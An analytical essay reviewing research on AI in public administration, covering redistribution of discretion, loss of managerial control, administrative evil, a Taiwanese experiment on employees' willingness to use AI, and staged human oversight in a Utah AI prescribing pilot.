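Studies of agencies that use AI suggest that discretion can move in several directions. In *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues (2020) used documents, a survey and interviews to study UK local authorities, which were then just starting to adopt predictive analytics and automated agents. They concluded that the change was "not just a shift from street-level to system-level discretion". Where decisions did move into the system, several groups with different kinds of knowledge helped design it. Other tools were used by front-line staff and changed what information they received. These findings predate generative AI, but they help correct the idea that a lone programmer takes over the caseworker's power.

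Goldsmith and Yang likewise argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of government. In Valencia, software flags possible irregularities in public procurement, and civil servants assess the warnings. Danish caseworkers can reject a system's suggestions for helping unemployed people. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, automation handles routine eligibility checks, leaving caseworkers more time for clients.

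However, staff who can overrule a system won't necessarily do so. Goldsmith and Yang also describe Swiss employment services, where caseworkers still made the decisions, but AI scores of employability nudged them towards clients who were easier to place. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, judges often ignored AI predictions of reoffending because they didn't understand how the tool worked. When Brazil's environmental police moved from street patrols towards screens and GPS data, commanders could watch their officers' decisions more closely. This gave more control to managers, whom the contrast between front-line staff and designers leaves out.

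Goldsmith and Yang are optimistic that AI can increase both discretion and accountability by giving staff better information and leaving a record for managers to check. Their paper is mainly conceptual, and its cases show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. An article on Goldsmith's approach from Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard website, goes further and treats Weberian rules and hierarchy as limits that digital cities may be able to outgrow, whereas Kim expects both to last.

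In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos (2025) asks which decisions governments should standardize at all. Anastasopoulos, who sat on Kim's dissertation committee, argues that because algorithms govern through statistical regularities, they can mishandle unusual cases and weaken people's claim to individual consideration. On this view, humans must keep control of decisions that involve fairness, equity or rights. Anastasopoulos proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials rather than replacing them, and citizens can still get an explanation and appeal decisions.

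Anastasopoulos's test can give a different answer from Bullock's. Stopping someone's benefit because a form is missing is a simple decision with little uncertainty, so Bullock's criteria would favour automating it. But stopping the benefit may leave a family without rent money, which is a reason to have a person review the case first. Anastasopoulos's test is better for deciding what government should automate, though Bullock's is more useful for predicting what it will automate. The centaur model still depends on what the official can see and do. A caseworker who has only the woman's averaged income, and no time to ask for her payslips, will probably approve the $5,200 debt.

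## Keeping human control and responsibility real

The caseworker who approves the $5,200 debt formally makes the final decision. In practice, the program's output determines the result, and the caseworker may later have to explain a decision that nobody at the agency examined. Kim sees the same problem in AI generally, where users are responsible for the results but can neither fully control the system nor predict what it will do.

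### Six challenges for public organizations

In their *Oxford Handbook* chapter, Bullock and colleagues single out two critical dangers, dehumanization and the loss of human control. They also identify six more specific challenges:

- Human officials have a smaller range of tasks.
- Human managers lose control.
- The structure of the bureaucracy changes.
- AI reshapes the bounded rationality of the organization's members.
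- Public organizations face a problem of value alignment, since their AI has to serve the values that they are supposed to serve.
- The balance between formal and informal communication shifts.

Several of these can worsen the loss of managerial control. Managers often learn to judge casework by doing it, so if AI takes over the casework, the next generation of managers may not recognize a bad decision. Managers also learn about problems through informal communication. A supervisor might hear over lunch that a new rule is hurting claimants with irregular pay, but not if only a program applies the rule.

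Scale is a more basic problem. Suppose a manager supervises ten caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a day, and rereads ten of the 200 decisions. An AI then replaces the caseworkers and decides 10,000 claims a day, getting one in 200 wrong. The manager still has time to reread only ten. Fifty people a day now receive a wrong decision, and the manager will see one of those decisions about once every 20 working days.

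This is awkward for Kim's theory, which relies on managers to coordinate everyone else's work. In "Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control", as Kim later summarises it, Bullock, Huang and Kim treated coordination as the managers' own specialised job and warned that AI's discretion could cause problems of institutional control. Kim also notes growing interest in "algorithmic management", in which AI does the managing. An agency that adopts it removes the managers Kim's theory relies on.

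Dehumanization is harder to define because Weber used the word for something he considered a virtue of bureaucracy. An official who sets feelings aside can't favour friends or punish people he dislikes. But Weber's official was still a person who could notice when a rule produced absurd results, and complain or resign. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that a public service stays stable partly because its members have different moral outlooks. These outlooks correct one another and allow someone to question an instruction or blow the whistle. An agency that replaces its staff with software gets Weber's impersonality without this safeguard, and claimants no longer have anyone to explain their circumstances to.

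Bullock and colleagues think that public organizations can preserve human dignity and control if they understand how bounded rationality, hierarchy, facts, specialization and human judgment affect one another. But they warn that Weber's and Simon's theories may become less relevant once bureaucracies mix humans and machines. Kim repeats this point in the dissertation, saying that conventional theories may have to change because they assume that humans are the only autonomous decision-makers.

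The warning is most serious for hierarchy. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability depends on responding to penalties, which people do because they can suffer, value their time and care about their rank. An AI system can be placed at the bottom of the organization chart without caring about any of this. Its superiors can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off, but these are technical powers, and if an agency rents its AI, the vendor may hold most of them.

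### Administrative evil

Losing control matters more because officials may not notice when something is going badly wrong. The American scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour explain why in their theory of administrative evil. People in a modern organization each handle a small technical part of the work and judge themselves by how well they do it, so they can contribute to serious harm without seeing it. In the case of the false debt, an analyst writes the averaging formula to specification, a caseworker approves the figure, and a collections officer sends a polite letter on time, so all three might get good performance reviews.

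In "Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil", Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim analyse the mechanism with agency theory from economics. The agent knows more about the work than the principal who delegated it, which causes two problems. The principal may be unable to tell a good agent from a bad one before the work starts, which economists call adverse selection. It may also be unable to see what the agent is doing once the work is under way, which creates moral hazard.

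Both problems can arise with AI. An agency might buy a fraud detector that does well in the vendor's demonstration but wrongly flags people whose names have several spellings. If investigators see only a risk score, and nobody checks who gets high scores, the agency won't discover these errors after the purchase either.

Young and colleagues trace administrative evil to causes in the individual, the organization and the wider culture, and they offer six propositions about how AI could make it more or less likely. A system that records every decision might reveal that false debts fall mainly on people with irregular pay, a pattern that no single caseworker would see.

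But a lack of information doesn't fully explain the harm, because Robodebt went ahead despite the lawyers' warning.

### Control at the top

In a forum post, Kim argues that control matters most at the top of the hierarchy and in other critical positions. Whoever sets the goals shapes all the work below, while a mistake by one agent at the bottom may affect only a few cases. Less senior positions can also be critical. A single AI system that assigns all the tasks, or checks the work of all the other systems, may matter more than the head of a department.

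Putting humans in these posts isn't enough to keep them in control, because formal authority can survive after real control is lost, as Niu argues in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026). A minister might sign every decision while AI systems choose which problems reach her desk, draft the options and report on the results. She still has all her legal powers and can refuse to sign, but if she simply follows the systems' advice, she has become the subordinate in Simon's sense of authority.

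Weber described a version of this problem with human officials, who are experts while the politician in charge of them is an amateur. AI could widen the gap, because it can produce far more analysis than any minister could read. To keep control, a minister needs some information that doesn't come through the AI and enough time to reject its advice for her own reasons.

### An experiment with managers and staff

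Kim's evidence about the people who would use and oversee AI comes from one online experiment, which National Taiwan University ran in September and October 2019. The participants were 1,200 full-time employees in Taiwan, half from the public sector and half from the private. Managers made up 30% of the public sample and 10% of the private one.

In each of 12 rounds, participants decided whether a person in a recorded image was the suspect in a photo, and then could change their answer. About 85% of them first saw a prediction from what looked like an AI, while the rest had no help. The "AI" was a conventional program that the researchers had scripted to seem either accurate or inaccurate. Participants never learned whether their own answers were right.

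Before the first round, the researchers randomly varied two pieces of information. Participants read that AI improves an organization's performance, that AI harms it, or nothing about AI's effects on it. They also read that either they or their supervisor was responsible for the task. Kim calls the condition in which participants were responsible "non-attributive", though the experiment had no condition in which nobody was responsible.

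Huang, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *A matter of perspective* that, among the 600 public employees, managers supported AI tools more than staff did. Managers' support also rose more over the exercise.

In the dissertation's second essay, Kim added the private sector and asked whether using the AI had changed people's minds. Participants had rated, before and after the exercise, how far they agreed with using AI for eight kinds of work, from operating machines to setting goals. Kim's estimates imply these averages on a five-point scale:

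| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with AI | 3.549 | 3.726 | +0.177 |
| Public, without AI | 3.459 | 3.609 | +0.150 |
| Private, with AI | 3.444 | 3.465 | +0.021 |
| Private, without AI | 3.413 | 3.432 | +0.019 |

The AI's effect in each sector is the difference between the two changes. It is 0.027 points for public employees and 0.002 for private ones, and neither effect is statistically significant. The effects Kim estimated separately for managers and staff are not significant either, so none of the four hypotheses about their roles has real support.

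Public employees as a whole became significantly more favourable, by 0.173 points, with a larger rise among managers (0.286) than staff (0.124). Private employees hardly changed. Kim sees the difference between the sectors as evidence, though only correlational, that AI appeals more to people in rule-bound organizations.

That overstates the evidence, since public employees who didn't use the AI became almost as much more favorable toward AI as those who did. Kim also cites a gap of 0.103 points between public employees with and without the AI, significant only at the looser 10% level. But 0.090 points of that gap existed before the exercise began.

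The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of AI on attitudes. The estimated effect of 0.027 points is imprecise because only about 90 public employees were in the group without AI. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of nearly 0.3.

### Who is willing to take responsibility

The third essay has a more interesting result. After the exercise, participants said whether they would use AI if their institution introduced it, and 86% in each sector said yes. Kim used a probit model to estimate what made a yes more likely:

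| Factor | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility on the user, not the supervisor | 0.662 | 0.350 |
| Use of the AI in the exercise | 0.519 | 0.292 (not significant) |
| More positive information about AI's performance | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.067 (not significant) |
| Being a manager | −0.227 (not significant) | −0.140 (not significant) |
| Higher ratings of AI's usefulness and ease of use | 0.877 | 1.248 |

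Public and private employees were more willing to use AI when they were responsible themselves than when a supervisor was. Kim had expected private employees, who can lose their jobs more easily, to feel reassured when a supervisor was responsible. If an employee has an 80% chance of agreeing to use AI when the supervisor is responsible, making the employee responsible raises that chance to about 93% in the public sector and 88% in the private sector. The difference between the sectors isn't significant.

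The researchers assigned responsibility at random, and the effect remains significant in every version of Kim's model. This is the best-supported finding in the two essays, although reading a passage in a survey is very different from facing a disciplinary hearing.

Kim's claim about performance information is much weaker. Kim reports in the abstract that public employees are more willing to use AI even when they have read bad news about its performance. The estimate behind this is indistinguishable from zero, with a difference of about half a percentage point between good news and bad for a typical public employee. Kim attributes the effect to public employees' job security and sense of duty, but the effect may not exist.

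Willingness may also depend on what the AI is for. *AI adoption in public administration* reports another experiment with public managers and staff, which found prevailing scepticism about AI for internal management. Kim's two essays concern "basic AI", here a program that gave advice on one yes-or-no question. The agents of 2026 can take many steps through a long task before anyone checks their work.

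Even for basic AI, being willing to use a system is different from being able to oversee it, and people who are eager to use it may check its output carelessly. Participants saw the prediction and chose whether to change their answer, which is closer to oversight, but Kim's essays analyse only their attitudes.

### Giving overseers the means to oversee

Making users responsible for an AI's mistakes helps when they can check its work, because it gives them a reason to do so. Otherwise, it only determines in advance who will be blamed.

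The Moral Agency Framework, which Schmitz and Bryson propose, covers both the duty and the means. It sets three conditions for bringing AI into a bureaucracy:

1. The agency maintains clear and just lines of accountability that lead to humans.
2. People whose work AI augments can verify that it is functioning correctly.
3. The agency introduces AI only where this doesn't weaken its legitimacy in carrying out the law or its stewardship, meaning its ability to provide long-term stability for the public and the government.

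The Taiwanese experiment addressed only part of the first condition, by telling people who was responsible. It couldn't address the second, because participants never found out whether they or the program had been right. The word "just" in the first condition also matters, because it would be unjust to blame a caseworker for a false debt if the agency had given her the averaged income and no payslips.

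Kim mentions the Chief AI Officers whom the US government has been appointing as an example of placing responsibility higher up. The survey result suggests that such posts won't make employees more eager to use AI, but they are still useful because a senior officer can demand test results from a vendor or suspend a system, which a caseworker usually can't. A sensible agency would hold the officer responsible for whether the system was fit to use, and the caseworker for the checks she had the time and information to make.

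Many public bodies are poorly organized to oversee AI agents. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on a literature review and interviews with civil servants, finds that traditional oversight relies on separate compliance units and occasional approvals. AI agents need continuous supervision, closer links between oversight and daily operations, and coordination across departments.

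This partly supports Kim's emphasis on managers, who are present during the work. But the manager who can read only ten of 10,000 decisions also needs tools that flag the doubtful ones, and the power to halt the system while she investigates.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and human oversight loosens in stages, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026).

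For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. The physician decides and can fairly answer for the result, as long as they look at the patient's case as well as the AI's recommendation. Niu's problem could appear even at this stage, because after 80 sensible recommendations in a row, the physician may approve the next one at a glance.

From then until the 500th patient, the AI decides and the physician reviews its decisions afterward. A patient may have started the treatment before anyone spots a mistake, so the physician can be held responsible for finding and correcting errors, but no longer for preventing them.

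After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample, so some patients will receive a prescription that no doctor reviews. The physician can be responsible for checking the sample and reporting problems. The people who built the system at Nolla and those who allowed it to operate in Utah on these terms should be responsible for the rest.

A clean record up to that point would be weak evidence that the AI doesn't cause rare harms. If it makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, it has about a 61% chance of making none with the first 500. A weekly sample of 20 patients would then have a 2% chance of including such a case. The state may reasonably accept that risk for a short list of acne treatments, but the same schedule would be reckless for drugs with dangerous interactions. By the last stage, whoever reads the weekly results and can put the AI back under full approval holds the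 critical post in Kim's sense.
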